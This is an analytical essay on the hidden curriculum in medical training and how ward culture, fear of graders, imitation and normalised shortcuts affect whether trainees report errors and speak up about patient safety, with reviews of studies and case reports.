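# The hidden curriculum and safety teaching in clinical training

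## What trainees are taught about safety, and what the hidden curriculum is

In medical education, the hidden curriculum is what students and junior doctors learn from the structure and culture of the places where they train, without anyone intending to teach it. The sociologist Frederic Hafferty brought the idea into medicine in the 1990s, at first in connection with ethics teaching, and writers on patient safety have since taken it up. Medical schools now teach students to report errors, to be open with patients about them and to question a colleague who is about to make one, but these writers hold that many hospitals then teach trainees the opposite by example. Wu and Busch (2019) put this view strongly in *Patient safety*, an editorial arguing that safety should count as a basic science of medicine. They write that hospitals have a culture of shame, blame and punishment around errors,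 and that a hidden curriculum reflecting that culture "sabotages attempts at classroom education". For that sentence they cite a single study, of how students and residents learn from mistakes. The claim may well be right, but it compares the strength of the hidden curriculum with that of classroom teaching, and it needs more support than one study.

### From the classroom to the ward

Medical students in the United States typically spend about two years mostly in classrooms and laboratories, then about two on clerkships, which are periods of supervised work on a hospital ward or in a clinic. Many other countries admit students straight from secondary school to longer courses that follow roughly the same order. After graduation, new doctors spend several years as residents, working in a hospital while training in a specialty such as surgery or paediatrics. Residents rank by seniority, and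 students rank below all of them. Attendings, called consultants in Britain, rank above the residents and are responsible for the patient. Nurses and pharmacists are outside this hierarchy, though an experienced nurse will often notice a mistake before the student does.

Attendings also grade students on their clerkships, often after asking the residents, and they assess the residents as well. In *The Role of the Hidden Curriculum in "On Doctoring" Courses*, Hafferty, Gaufberg and O'Donnell (2015) point out that these judgments can go into the dean's letter, a school's account of a student's record, which may decide where that student gets a residency. They describe students as living in great fear of offending the faculty who grade them, and they think the fear is reasonable. A student who tells an attending that he is about to operate on the wrong knee is correcting someone who may influence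 where she gets a residency. He may thank her, but she has no way of knowing that beforehand.

### The safety lessons

Much of current safety teaching comes from *To Err Is Human*, a report that the American Institute of Medicine published in 1999. Its best-known lesson is that harm comes largely from the way a health system organises care, and that blaming the last person to touch the patient leaves the hazard in place. Wu and Busch agree, but add that individuals must feel accountable too, because a hospital that looks only for system fixes will stop trying to change what people do. Students therefore learn to look for causes in the rota, the drug labels and the handover between shifts, as well as in the actions of the person giving the injection.

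The World Health Organization's curriculum guide for medical schools covers eleven topics, including teamwork, infection control, medication safety and human factors (how fatigue, stress or poor communication lead to errors). According to Wu and Busch's summary of the guide, learning from errors depends on telling colleagues about incidents, and engaging with patients includes being open with them when something has gone wrong. *Undergraduate medical students’ perceptions and intentions regarding patient safety during clinical clerkship* adds that a strong safety culture depends partly on speaking up without fear of blame or retribution.

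Speaking up, error reporting and error disclosure are separate acts. Suppose a resident draws up ten times the intended dose of a drug while a student watches. If the student questions the dose before the injection, she is speaking up. If the patient receives the overdose, she or the resident can enter the event in the hospital's reporting system, which is error reporting. A report can also cover a near miss, such as an overdose caught in time. Telling the patient or the family is error disclosure.

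Reporting, speaking up and disclosure involve different audiences and different risks. A report can often wait until the end of the shift, and some systems accept it without a name. Speaking up happens within seconds, directly to a superior and usually in front of other people. Disclosure exposes a doctor to a patient's anger and perhaps to a lawsuit, and the attending normally does it, with the student at most present. A ward could do well on one of these and badly on the others, but researchers often measure only one, frequently by asking students what they would do. Findings about report forms are weak evidence of who would stop a surgeon.

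Students get less teaching about safety than one might think. Wu and Busch describe a ten-hour course for first-year students at Johns Hopkins University, a three-day course there for second-years shortly before they start on the wards, and a five-hour course for senior students in Britain. All three courses improved knowledge, and the two American ones also improved attitudes or students' confidence in their own abilities, but these outcomes don't show how students behaved on a ward. Elsewhere, according to *Undergraduate medical students’ perceptions and intentions*, schools often fold the main elements of safety into general training in clinical methods and never teach them explicitly. Wu and Busch also list crowded timetables, lack of money and a shortage of teachers who know the subject as obstacles. When a graduate fails to report an error, the hidden curriculum on the ward may have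 overridden the formal teaching, or the graduate may have had too little formal teaching in the first place.

### From Jackson's classrooms to Hafferty's hospitals

The educational researcher Philip Jackson coined the phrase "hidden curriculum" in *Life in Classrooms* (1968), a book about American elementary schools. In the chapter *The Daily Grind*, he calculates that a child who goes to kindergarten and seldom misses a day spends a little more than seven thousand hours in classrooms before junior high school. Besides spelling and arithmetic, children learn in those hours to cope with crowds, praise and power. They wait their turn, live under constant evaluation, and discover what the encyclopedia entry *hidden curriculum* (2018) describes as the distinction between the powerful and the powerless.

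Jackson's discussion of praise is the part of his work most relevant to hospitals. He observes that a teacher who praises a right answer is rewarding more than knowledge, since she would have punished the child for copying the same answer from a neighbour's paper. Pupils learn which conduct earns approval and how to fake it, by feigning interest or by raising a hand when the teacher asks who has finished the homework, even if they haven't. He concludes that getting on in school partly means "learning how to falsify our behavior". Pupils also have to please both their teacher and their classmates. He describes a second-grade teacher who complimented a boy on his graceful dancing while the other boys teased him for it.

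A student on a clerkship also has two audiences, the examiners of her safety course and the team on her ward, and she can satisfy both without believing either. Trainees' behavior in front of the people who grade them is therefore an unreliable guide to what they have learned.

Hafferty and Franks applied the idea of a hidden curriculum to medicine in *The hidden curriculum, ethics teaching, and the structure of medical education* (1994). Doctors and the public were then calling for more ethics teaching in medical schools, and they questioned whether more courses were the answer. They argued that medical training as a whole is moral training, that formal ethics instruction is a small part of it, and that most of what shapes a doctor's professional identity lies outside the official programme. *What We Don’t Know We Are Teaching*, Gofton and Regehr's 2006 article for orthopaedic surgeons,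 quotes them on formal instruction that "occupies a marginal presence in the training structure", and adds that Hafferty and Franks admitted to being deliberately inflammatory.

They doubted the value of adding ethics instruction while ignoring the culture around it, but they did not reject ethics courses. In the same paper, they challenge a belief they thought prevalent in medicine, that no course or curriculum could decisively influence a student's conduct, and they finish with advice on making ethics a seamless part of training.

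Four years later, Hafferty (1998), in *Beyond curriculum reform*, separated three curricula. *The influence of personal and environmental factors on professionalism in medical education* reproduces his definitions:

- The formal curriculum is "the stated, intended, and formally offered and endorsed curriculum", in other words what a school says that it teaches and examines.
- The informal curriculum is unscripted, mostly improvised teaching that passes between staff and students in daily contact.
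- The hidden curriculum is a set of influences at "the level of organizational structure and culture", such as whom a hospital promotes and what it tolerates.

Hafferty explained the hidden curriculum to the Association of American Medical Colleges with a more everyday comparison. Drivers grow up knowing both the speed limit on the sign and the speed at which the police will actually stop them.

Informal teaching is easily confused with the hidden curriculum. If a resident tells a student that nobody on this ward bothers with the form for a missed dose, that is informal teaching. Hafferty and colleagues point out that such workarounds are not hidden, since everyone knows both the rule and the workaround. If the hospital keeps promoting a surgeon whom the nurses are afraid to interrupt, the lesson is hidden in the stricter sense, because nobody has to say it. Many authors use "hidden curriculum"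 for both. *Effects of the Hidden Curriculum in Medical Education* (Parra Larrotta, Hernández Rincón and colleagues, 2025) calls this usage inaccurate, and there are deeper disputes about whether the concept has grown too broad to be useful.

Hafferty and colleagues also observe that new trainees notice a place's inconsistencies acutely but stop noticing them as they settle in. If so, this should concern anyone planning a study, because the trainees who have absorbed a ward's norms most thoroughly may be the worst people to ask about them.

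In 1998, Hafferty named four places to look for the hidden curriculum: institutional policies, evaluation, the allocation of resources, and institutional slang. Some invented examples show what an investigator interested in safety might find in each. A hospital may have a policy of sending every incident report to the manager of the person who filed it, even if trainees were told at orientation that the workplace was blame-free. The evaluation form for a clerkship may have boxes for knowledge, punctuality and getting on with the team, but none for raising a concern. A hospital may buy reporting software but employ nobody to answer the reports, so a trainee who files one never hears back. Staff may call filing a report "writing someone up", which implies discipline, even though trainees were taught in the safety course that reports are for learning.

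These definitions allow for good lessons as well as bad ones. For example, an attending who reports her own mistake in front of students teaches them something that is not on the timetable. *Hidden Curricula, Ethics, and Professionalism* (Lehmann, 2018), a position paper of the American College of Physicians, includes both positive and negative lessons. Of the 29 papers that Parra Larrotta and colleagues reviewed, 27 reported at least one good effect and 17 at least one bad one, with six describing a reinforcement of hierarchy. These totals reflect what researchers chose to write about, and the reviewers set out to exclude quantitative research and did not grade the quality of the remaining papers. The totals therefore cannot show whether good or bad effects are more common in any hospital. *The Positive Influence of the Hidden Curriculum in Medical Education* (Meyer, Archer and Smit, 2025)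 gathered 23 papers on good effects, including accounts of teams that made students more confident by responding well to their input. Because the papers were selected for being positive, they do not show how common such teams are.

### Four claims in one

Hafferty once wrote that most of what students learn in medical school comes from the hidden curriculum. Neelon (2021) quotes the sentence and then asks whether it can be correct. The difficulty is that the thesis of a workplace that overrides the classroom contains four separate claims:

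1. Norms contrary to the safety course are present in the workplace.
2. Trainees take those norms on.
3. The norms outweigh what the formal curriculum taught.
4. Their effect lasts after training ends.

Showing that contrary norms are present requires observing staff at work or asking trainees what they have seen. Many accounts of attendings concealing errors would establish that attendings do this, but not that the students who watched went on to do the same. Some students may have resolved never to conceal errors. Meyer and colleagues cite work in which students who reflected on conflicting experiences identified conduct to avoid as well as conduct to adopt.

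To find out whether trainees adopt the norms, researchers need to measure the trainees before and after they reach the wards, or compare trainees who worked on different wards. Some of the evidence should come from times when no grader is watching, because trainees, like Jackson's pupils, may act differently when they are being graded.

The claim that the workplace outweighs teaching is the hardest to test, because a study has to account for both influences at once. *Undergraduate medical students' attitudes towards medical errors and patient safety* comes close to the right design. It compares students at two universities in the Gaza Strip who had very similar clinical training, in the same facilities and under the same teachers, but only one university gave structured safety teaching in the fourth year. Students from that university held significantly more positive views on error reporting.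 This counts against the view that clinical experience simply cancels out classroom teaching, though the study measured attitudes, and the two student bodies may have differed in other ways.

To study lasting effects, researchers have to find people years after training, preferably after they have changed hospitals. A doctor who still works where she trained may be keeping quiet because of what she learned as a student or because of who is in charge now.

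### Reading an odds ratio

Many studies in this field report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. For example, if 60 of 100 students who had seen a senior doctor report an error say they would report one themselves, and 40 of 100 who had never seen this say the same, the odds are 60/40, or 1.5, in the first group and 40/60, or 0.67, in the second. The odds ratio is 1.5 divided by 0.67, or 2.25. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups. In this example, 60 per cent is only 1.5 times 40 per cent, so an odds ratio of 2.25 does not mean "2.25 times as many". When an outcome is common, an odds ratio makes the difference between groups look larger than the percentages do.

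A 95 per cent confidence interval shows how precisely a study has estimated the number. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true value. For the imaginary students the interval runs from about 1.3 to 4.0, so the data fit poorly with there being no difference between the groups. With 20 students in each group and the same percentages, it would run from about 0.6 to 8.0. That range includes 1, which means no difference, so such a small study could not rule out that students who had seen a senior report an error were no more willing to report than the others, or even slightly less willing. Even a narrow interval does not explain why two groups differ. Students who had seen a senior doctor report an error may have sought out conscientious seniors in the first place.

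## How a workplace could outweigh a classroom

Suppose a study found that students who train under secretive seniors become more secretive themselves. Several processes could explain this. The students may copy what they see, fear the person who grades them, stop noticing the danger, or want other doctors to accept them as doctors. Writers on the hidden curriculum often fail to distinguish these processes, but each should affect behaviour differently and calls for a different remedy.

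### Copying the senior

The psychologist Albert Bandura argued that people pick up behaviour by watching others, without anyone rewarding or punishing them for it, which he called observational learning. In his best-known experiments, from the 1960s, young children watched an adult attack an inflatable doll. Children who also saw the adult punished copied the attack less. They had still learned the behaviour, because they could reproduce it about as well as the other children when the experimenter offered them rewards for doing so.

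The usual term for this in medicine is role-modelling. Hafferty and Martimianakis (2018), in *A Rose by Other Names*, trace the idea to the sociologist Robert Merton's work on medical students. They note that writers on the hidden curriculum widely treat it as the main way informal lessons are passed on.

If trainees are imitating, they should keep copying when nobody is judging them. A student who has watched residents give drugs without checking the patient's wristband would skip the check herself when alone. The copying should also be fairly specific, since watching someone skip a wristband check gives a student no practice in concealing an overdose. Good conduct should spread the same way as bad conduct. Meyer and colleagues found positive role-modelling to be one of four themes in the literature on the hidden curriculum's benefits.

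Imitation doesn't explain omissions as well, though, and many safety concerns involve omissions. A student can see a resident skip a check, but she can't easily tell that he never filed a report, since he might have filed it later from the office. Unless seniors talk about what they leave out, imitation explains bedside workarounds better than missing reports.

### Fear of the person who grades you

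The management scholar Amy Edmondson introduced team psychological safety as a shared belief that the team is safe for "interpersonal risk taking", such as asking a naive question or pointing out a mistake. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), she studied 51 teams in a manufacturing company. Teams that felt safer engaged in more learning behavior, which was associated with better performance. A team's confidence in its own ability made no difference to how much it learned once she controlled for psychological safety.

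Psychological safety is easy to confuse with friendliness. Boston University's staff guide *Psychological Safety* quotes Edmondson's warning that a close-knit group may be less willing to disagree. *LIVES 2017 psychological safety vital to patient care* records a hospital example she gave at a medical conference in 2017. A nurse on a night shift thinks a patient's dose looks a bit high. She considers ringing the attending at home, but decides against it when she remembers how he disparaged her abilities the last time she rang.

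Silence caused by this kind of fear should vary with the senior's rank and manner. Nembhard and Edmondson (2006), in *Making it safe*, tested a similar idea by surveying staff in 23 neonatal intensive care units. As they expected, doctors felt safest, nurses less safe and respiratory therapists least safe. The size of the gap differed between units, and status mattered less where leaders invited and appreciated other people's contributions.

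These results fit the fear explanation well, but they come from a survey. Staff who already feel safe may rate their leaders more highly, so inclusive leadership may not have caused the difference. All the units were also running improvement projects, which may make them more open than most, and the survey compared professions rather than students and attendings. An experiment in which a surgeon encouraged some students to speak and discouraged others addresses the question more directly.

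Fear at work can stop a student from acting on what the safety course taught her, but unlike imitation, it does not make her unlearn it. She still knows that the dose is wrong and still thinks somebody should say so. She would probably tick the right box on a confidential questionnaire and might file an anonymous report. If she moves to a gentler attending, she should start speaking up fairly soon.

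A researcher could separate the effects of imitation and fear by studying attendings who are kind but careless, or harsh but scrupulous. If students imitate their seniors, they should pick up careless habits from the kind attending and scrupulous ones from the harsh attending. If fear governs what students do, they should feel free to question the kind attending's careless habits but keep quiet under the harsh one. Comparing "good" wards with "bad" ones won't separate these effects if the careless seniors are also the frightening ones.

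### Shortcuts that have not hurt anyone yet

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986. After earlier flights, engineers had found damage to the seals of the shuttle's booster rockets that the design did not allow for. Each safe return made it easier to treat the damage as an acceptable risk, without anyone having to be frightened or dishonest.

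Hospital trainees can come to believe from experience that a dangerous shortcut is safe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that skipping a certain check harms a patient once in a thousand times. A trainee who skips it 200 times has about an 82 per cent chance of never seeing any harm, so she will probably conclude that the check is a waste of time. If thirty trainees each do the same, the hospital should expect about six injured patients. The evidence that the shortcut is dangerous is scattered among people who have each seen one accident or none. Error reporting is supposed to bring that evidence together, but staff who regard the shortcut as normal have little reason to report it.

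This drift should be gradual and grow with uneventful time on the ward. It should affect attendings too, even though nobody grades them. A serious accident should interrupt it, at least for a while. It should also be hard to detect in interviews if trainees stop noticing a hospital's inconsistencies as they settle in, as Hafferty and colleagues observed. The most direct test would be to ask trainees in their first week how dangerous they think a particular shortcut is, and again six months later. A student who merely fears her attending should give about the same answer both times.

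Not every workaround is normalised in Vaughan's sense. Hafferty and Martimianakis suggest that where everybody knows a workaround breaks the rules, staff share a sense of how far they can bend a rule without losing their standing. That sense has more to do with group membership than with the perception of risk.

### Wanting to belong

Students want to become doctors, which requires other doctors to recognise them as such, as well as passing examinations. If residents treat a colleague who files reports as disloyal, or one who asks for help as weak, a student may conform even though nobody has threatened her.

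The wish to belong should make trainees conform to the group they hope to join. A student set on surgery should take on surgeons' habits more readily than a classmate who plans to enter psychiatry, even if both have the same attending and need the same grade. Both should still feel pressure to conform in front of fellow students, who have no power over them. The effect should also outlast the clerkship, whereas fear of a grader should fade once the grade is in. Whether the wish to belong undermines or supports the safety course depends on the group, and it would support the course in a department that prides itself on discussing its mistakes openly.

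One motive for silence may also turn into another. In *You are not allowed to break down*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2026) propose a sequence for psychiatry trainees in China. A trainee has a frightening experience, perhaps with a violent patient, and learns from a senior's dismissive reply or a classmate's uncomfortable silence that she must not show her fear. She hides it, and in time she may stop acknowledging it even to herself. The article is theoretical and is about emotions rather than errors, and Zhou and colleagues say that direct evidence for the complete sequence is limited. If something similar happens with safety concerns, a student who at first keeps quiet out of fear could come to think that competent doctors keep quiet, and moving her to a gentler attending would then no longer be enough.

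Zhou and colleagues also point out that peers can have the opposite effect by giving trainees a less risky place to talk about difficult experiences.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers help to show how a good course could have no visible effect. Imagine that a student speaks up only if

p × h × B > q × C

where p is the chance that she is right, h is the chance that the senior heeds her, and B is the value of preventing the harm. On the other side, q is the chance that she is punished for speaking and C is what the punishment costs her. Let B be 10, h be 0.2 and q be 0.6. A safety course makes her better at recognising errors and raises p from 0.4 to 0.6. The table compares two wards, one where punishment is severe (C = 4) and one where it is mild (C = 1.6).

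| | Expected gain | Expected cost, severe ward | Expected cost, mild ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 0.8 | 2.4 (stays silent) | 0.96 (stays silent) |
| After the course | 1.2 | 2.4 (stays silent) | 0.96 (speaks up) |

The course is equally good in both columns. On the severe ward, no amount of teaching students to recognise errors would be enough, because even a student who was certain to be right would expect to gain only 2 by speaking up and lose 2.4. A student who had taken the course would speak up there only if the chance of being heeded rose above 0.4, twice what it was.

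With these numbers, the course changes what she does only if C is between about 1.3 and 2. Below that range she would speak up even without the course, and above it she stays silent despite the course. Two honest evaluations of the same course could therefore reach opposite conclusions because they took place in different hospitals. Neither would measure how strongly classrooms or workplaces influence trainees in general.

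The result also depends on what seniors punish. The example holds q at 0.6 whether or not the student is right. If the severe ward punished her only when she was wrong, q would be 1 − p. The course would then lower her expected penalty from 2.4 to 1.6, which is still more than the gain of 1.2. But a slightly better course that raised p to 0.7 would lead her to speak up, with a gain of 1.4 against a penalty of 1.2. Good teaching can more easily overcome a ward that punishes only mistaken challenges than one that punishes challenges whether or not they are right.

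Nobody has shown that students make this calculation, and a student who is imitating a senior isn't calculating. But the terms help sort out the other explanations. Normalisation makes the danger look smaller, and the wish to belong adds the disapproval of colleagues to C. Rank can affect nearly every term in the formula. Nembhard and Edmondson review research in which people of low status tend to underestimate what they have to contribute, which lowers their own estimate of p. They also cite an analysis of malpractice cases in which doctors had ignored important information from nurses, so a junior's low estimate of h may be realistic.

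### What researchers have meant by the term

Little of the literature on the hidden curriculum would let anyone choose between these explanations. Lawrence and colleagues conducted a scoping review, which maps the amount and kind of writing on a topic without grading its quality. They searched nine databases, most recently in March 2017, and found 3,747 records on the hidden, informal or implicit curriculum in medicine. They kept 197 articles, of which 84 were qualitative studies, 71 were opinion pieces and only 12 were quantitative studies. The rest were reviews and mixed-method studies.

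The two most common quantitative instruments measured how patient-centred care was, and neither covered error reporting or speaking up. Of the 109 empirical studies, 76 came from the United States, Canada or Central America. Two came from Africa and none from South America, although doctors on those continents may work under quite different hierarchies.

Lawrence and colleagues found four overlapping meanings of "hidden curriculum". The most common, used in 82 articles, was close to Hafferty's own and concerned an institution's structure and culture. In 57 articles it meant learning through contact with other people, which Hafferty would call informal. In 40 it meant almost anything students learn outside formal instruction, and in 20 it meant lessons that nobody intends to teach. Some articles combined several meanings, and 41 gave no definition.

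The claim that the workplace outweighs the classroom depends on what "hidden curriculum" means. If it means everything that students learn outside formal teaching, it includes how to calm a frightened child and where the ward keeps its needles. Students learn most of what they know that way, so the claim is then close to true by definition, and we can't infer from it whether working on a ward where staff hide errors undoes a course on reporting them.

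Most of the literature also treats the hidden curriculum as harmful, or as inherently in conflict with formal teaching. Balboni and colleagues, whom Lawrence and colleagues quote, define it as a process that instils values "in tension with the ideals of the medical profession". An investigator who starts from that definition can't find that a ward's hidden curriculum supports what the school teaches, because the definition excludes that possibility.

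Reviewers still assert that the hidden curriculum is a stronger influence than classroom teaching. Lawrence and colleagues say so in their introduction, and Parra Larrotta and colleagues conclude that the hidden curriculum "surpasses traditional classroom learning" in shaping students' ethical conduct, although they had planned to exclude the quantitative studies that might have compared the two.

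### Whether to retire the term

MacLeod (2014), in the editorial *The hidden curriculum*, had already asked whether medicine still needed the concept. According to Hafferty and Martimianakis, she argued that a once radical idea had become commonplace, and that it was odd to keep calling practices hidden when everyone could recognise them. The singular term also obscured the existence of many hidden curricula. Her most important objection was that the label might "allow us to disavow ourselves of responsibility". If a school knows that attendings humiliate students who ask questions, calling this part of the hidden curriculum makes it sound mysterious, when the school could simply deal with the attendings. She thought that educators had become very good at identifying such problems and should now fix them.

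Lawrence and colleagues kept the term but asked researchers to state which meaning they intend and which setting they are studying, and to develop more quantitative measures. Developing such measures is still difficult. *Assessing the hidden curriculum in medical education*, a later review with searches up to August 2023, starts from the observation that the best ways to assess the hidden curriculum are not well known.

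Hafferty and Martimianakis accept all of MacLeod's points but still want to keep the concept. They agree that authors should define their terms, but they had expected worse and were encouraged that only 41 of 197 articles had failed to do so. They also see no harm in using a variety of terms, because they think different words can help researchers see different things. Hafferty keeps a list of terms for the parts of a learning environment that are not formal, and by then it had reached 29.

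Their best argument is that a search for the phrase "hidden curriculum" misses relevant work. A national survey by Campbell and colleagues found that American doctors generally agreed with proposed professional norms but did not always report acting on them. This finding bears directly on the hidden curriculum, but a keyword search would miss it because the survey never uses the term. Such a search would also miss much of the work on psychological safety. Lawrence and colleagues also limited their review to articles dealing with medical students, leaving out those solely about residents or nurses. The count of 12 quantitative studies therefore shows how little quantitative research uses the term, and there may be better evidence about silence on the wards in research that uses other terms.

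The defence is less convincing as an answer to the problem of testing. Hafferty and Martimianakis describe the concept as a general framework for exploring gaps between formal and other social processes. A framework that broad is good for suggesting where to look, but it is hard to imagine a result that would count against it. Narrower claims could be shown to be false, such as the claim that students stop questioning doses because a particular attending mocks them, or that they skip a check because they have seen residents skip it.

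One criticism should affect how people use the mechanisms above. *Humanism, the hidden curriculum, and educational reform*, an earlier review by Martimianakis, Michalec and colleagues, examined 200 articles and found a preoccupation with the moral decline of doctors who teach. The resulting reforms mostly aimed to correct individual students and teachers, and gave little thought to how institutions produce the behaviour. Martimianakis and colleagues argue that medical educators turned a concept meant for studying institutions into one about personal failings. If students keep quiet because the attending they would have to correct also writes their assessment, a workshop on courage would not remove that reason. The hospital could instead have someone else write the assessment.

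## Ethnographies, interviews and case reports

In a 2015 blog post on clinical safety, Jordi Varela retells the story of Joshua Liao, a medical student on an obstetrics clerkship. After a moderately complicated birth, a resident asked Liao to remove the placenta. He did not know how and was afraid to say so. He tried anyway and tore the umbilical cord, and the bleeding forced the attending to step in. The resident got a reprimand, and Liao had to leave the room. He spent another couple of weeks in obstetrics and never heard anyone mention the incident.

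Liao, Thomas and Bell (2014), in *Speaking up about the dangers of the hidden curriculum*, use the case to argue that hierarchy and disruptive behaviour make people less willing to speak up about hazards. They want hospitals to ask students for feedback and to promote better communication. They also contend that subtle behaviour endangers patients far more often than open bullying does. That may be true, but one case can't establish how often either endangers patients, and subtle behaviour is especially hard to count.

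To speak up, Liao would have had to admit his own ignorance, whereas a student who sees a resident draw up an overdose would have to correct someone else's mistake. The resident could have prevented the injury by asking Liao whether he had done this before. The story doesn't indicate what Liao's school had taught him about safety, so it can't show that his experience on the ward overrode what he learned in class. It does show that he kept quiet without coming to approve of keeping quiet, since he later published an article about it.

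Munyikwa wrote *Vulnerability as strength* in response to the article while she was a medical student at the University of Pennsylvania. Her school taught patient safety partly in small groups, where her classmates wanted to know how to handle the hierarchy and avoid retaliation. They had learned that open communication was best, but the advice seemed to assume an ideal team, and on real teams they were "often scared into silence". They still believed what the course had taught them, so fear seems to explain their silence better than imitation does. The course also let them find out that their classmates had the same problem.

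### What surgeons forgave

A case report covers one bad day. An ethnographer stays long enough to see how a group usually treats mistakes. The sociologist Charles Bosk spent eighteen months in the 1970s observing surgeons and their residents at an American teaching hospital. Bosk, in *Forgive and Remember*, the book he published in 1979, divided the errors that surgeons recognised into four types:

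- A technical error is a failure of skill by someone who is trying to do the job properly, such as a stitch that leaks.
- A judgmental error is a wrong decision, such as operating on a patient who should have waited.
- A normative error is a failure to meet the obligations of the role, such as hiding a complication from the attending or neglecting a patient.
- A quasi-normative error is a breach of one attending's personal rules, such as using a dressing that he dislikes but the surgeon next door prefers.

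Attendings expected residents to make technical and judgmental errors, and forgave them if the resident admitted the mistake and did not repeat it. They were much less forgiving of normative errors, which they took as evidence about the resident's character. Failing to keep the attending informed was among the worst things a resident could do. A resident who botched a procedure and called the attending immediately was in less trouble than one who didn't tell the attending that a patient had got worse overnight.

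Residents on these services had a strong reason to be candid about their own mistakes, but they owed that candour to the attending. A resident could satisfy him completely without reporting the error to the hospital or disclosing it to the patient. Quasi-normative errors also taught residents to treat a senior's preferences almost as moral rules. Someone who has learned this will probably hesitate to tell an attending that his method is dangerous. An investigator who asked whether residents admitted errors might therefore have formed the opposite impression of the department from one who asked whether they challenged their seniors.

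Surgeons now use Bosk's categories in their own teaching. In a post for the Association for Academic Surgery, one teacher describes using the four categories to prepare students for their first year as residents. The teacher told them they would need to be ready to appease the quasi-norms of their attendings and senior residents, learn from them, and not get too stressed. The teacher was explaining the unwritten rules openly and advising students to live with them.

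Bosk watched people at work, so he did not depend on what they chose to tell him. But he studied only one training programme, half a century ago, whose attendings had served in army field hospitals in Korea. He also found that surgeons there differed a great deal. In a later commentary, *Is the "Surgical Personality" a Threat to Patient Safety?*, Bosk (2006) recalls one surgeon who tyrannised nurses and residents and abused them in public. He writes that if he had followed only that man, he might have mistaken the boorishness for part of being an excellent surgeon. But he also followed colleagues who got the same results while treating people with respect.

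The commentary concerns a seven-year-old boy with leukaemia who was having a device implanted for his chemotherapy. The surgeon was struggling to reach a vein and shouting at the staff. An X-ray technician and the anaesthetist both saw the guidewire appear to enter the left side of the heart, but neither spoke, because this surgeon was known for berating people who offered unsolicited advice. When the boy's blood pressure fell, the anaesthetist said that the device was in the sac around the heart and demanded that the surgeon drain the sac immediately. The surgeon closed the incision first, and the boy deteriorated for another ten minutes before somebody drained the blood. He survived, but he needed a second operation several weeks later and part of his chemotherapy was delayed.

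Neither of the witnesses who stayed silent was a student waiting for a grade, so whatever stopped them from speaking was not confined to training. Changing only how a hospital assesses students would not have addressed it. The anaesthetist's demand also failed at first, so the problem was not only a lack of courage.

### Humiliation and encouragement at one British school

Lempp and Seale (2004), in *The hidden curriculum in undergraduate medical education*, interviewed 36 students from all five years of one medical school in the United Kingdom. They combined random selection with quotas for sex and ethnicity, but 13 of the students they approached refused.

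Twenty-one students reported 29 incidents of humiliation, 19 that had happened to them and 10 that they had seen or heard about. Senior doctors were responsible for 21 of the incidents, and men for all but one. A third-year student described a consultant who fired questions at them beside a patient, in front of two junior doctors, and grew angrier as they failed to answer. After things like that, the student said, "you don't even have the confidence to take blood".

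But 26 of the 36 students also named staff who had encouraged and motivated them, 46 people in all. Since 21 students reported a humiliation, at least 11 must have reported both a humiliation and a good role model. Counting only the kind teachers or only the cruel ones would misdescribe what these students experienced. Authors who cite the paper only for "teaching by humiliation" leave out the encouragement that students also reported.

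The connection with safety is also indirect. Eleven of the incidents began when a student couldn't answer a question and eight when a student examined a patient badly. Lempp and Seale do not describe any in which a senior humiliated a student for pointing out a danger. The incidents could plausibly teach students to hide ignorance, as Liao did in the delivery room. Thirteen students also spoke of needing to impress senior doctors, which is another reason not to admit that a task is beyond them.

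One comparison in the paper comes close to testing whether clinical training changes students. Of the 23 students in the clinical years, 16 said that competition rather than cooperation was the defining characteristic of medicine, compared with 2 of the 13 students in earlier years. The gap is large, but the two groups were different people at different stages of training, and a student who calls medicine competitive may still dislike the competition.

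Some trainees come to defend harsh treatment. For *"Teaching by humiliation" and mistreatment of medical students in clinical rotations*, Scott, Caldwell and colleagues (2015) gave students at two Australian schools an anonymous questionnaire with room for comments, and 146 of 151 returned it. Of the 108 who said that teachers had humiliated them on adult rotations, 44 considered it useful for learning. Some wrote that it was meant to toughen them up. One called public questioning "a fantastic way to learn", as long as it came without insults. An article from the American Medical Association quotes a resident in a Canadian study who said that people never forget a lesson if someone yells at them.

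These remarks are better evidence than complaints would be that trainees take on a norm, because the speakers have adopted the reasoning of the people who humiliated them. But they are still opinions about teaching, and nobody followed these students to see whether they later humiliated their own juniors.

Of the Australian students, 29 per cent reported experiencing humiliation in paediatrics, against 74 per cent on adult rotations. The same students answered both questions, so a difference in temperament can't explain the gap. However, the adult figure covers several rotations, including medicine, surgery and general practice, so students had more time to meet an unpleasant teacher than they did in the single paediatric rotation.

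### What trainees say about errors

In *Medical students' experiences with medical errors*, Martinez and Lo (2008) analysed essays by medical students, who often reported witnessing errors. The students felt that residents and attendings were reluctant to disclose errors to patients appropriately or to support colleagues who had made them. These findings bear more directly on safety than most of the work on humiliation, but they reflect the students' judgment of their seniors. An attending may have spoken to the family after the student went home, and the student may not have known what the hospital's lawyers or managers had already arranged.

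In *Learning from mistakes*, Fischer, Mazor and colleagues (2006) interviewed 59 students and residents by telephone at one American academic medical centre. Wu and Busch appear to cite this study for their claim that the hidden curriculum sabotages classroom education. The trainees did describe conflict between what the institution recommended and what individuals did. Many were unsure whether it was their place to start a discussion after an error, or how to do so, and some said it was difficult to report errors to the seniors who evaluated them. They asked for more open discussion and for faculty to talk about their own errors.

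A trainee who is confused about her role, or who wants to hear more about her teachers' mistakes, may have had too little safety teaching, but that teaching has not been undermined. Fischer and colleagues recommended clear instructions on what to do after an error and a longer curriculum built on real cases, which would be odd advice if experience on the ward inevitably overrode teaching. The trainees' views on near misses, however, conflict with a standard lesson of safety courses, that near misses let people learn without patients being harmed. No trainee felt that near misses taught them better than actual errors, and many thought they learned most when a patient had come to harm.

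Essays can also make bad responses to juniors' concerns seem more common than they are, even if every essay is accurate. Suppose a student watches juniors raise a concern 50 times during her clerkships and the senior responds well 49 times. If her school asks for an essay about an experience that troubled her, she will write about the one time the senior responded badly. A teacher who collects 100 such essays will have 100 accounts of seniors responding badly, from wards where they responded well 98 per cent of the time.

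The same goes for published cases. A column in The New York Times (2007) recounts how medical students for years performed pelvic examinations on anaesthetised women who had not consented, because senior obstetricians said it was the best way to learn the anatomy. Many students were uncomfortable, but most were afraid to object. The column also mentions senior physicians who welcomed feedback from their juniors, but their ordinary work is unlikely to prompt an article.

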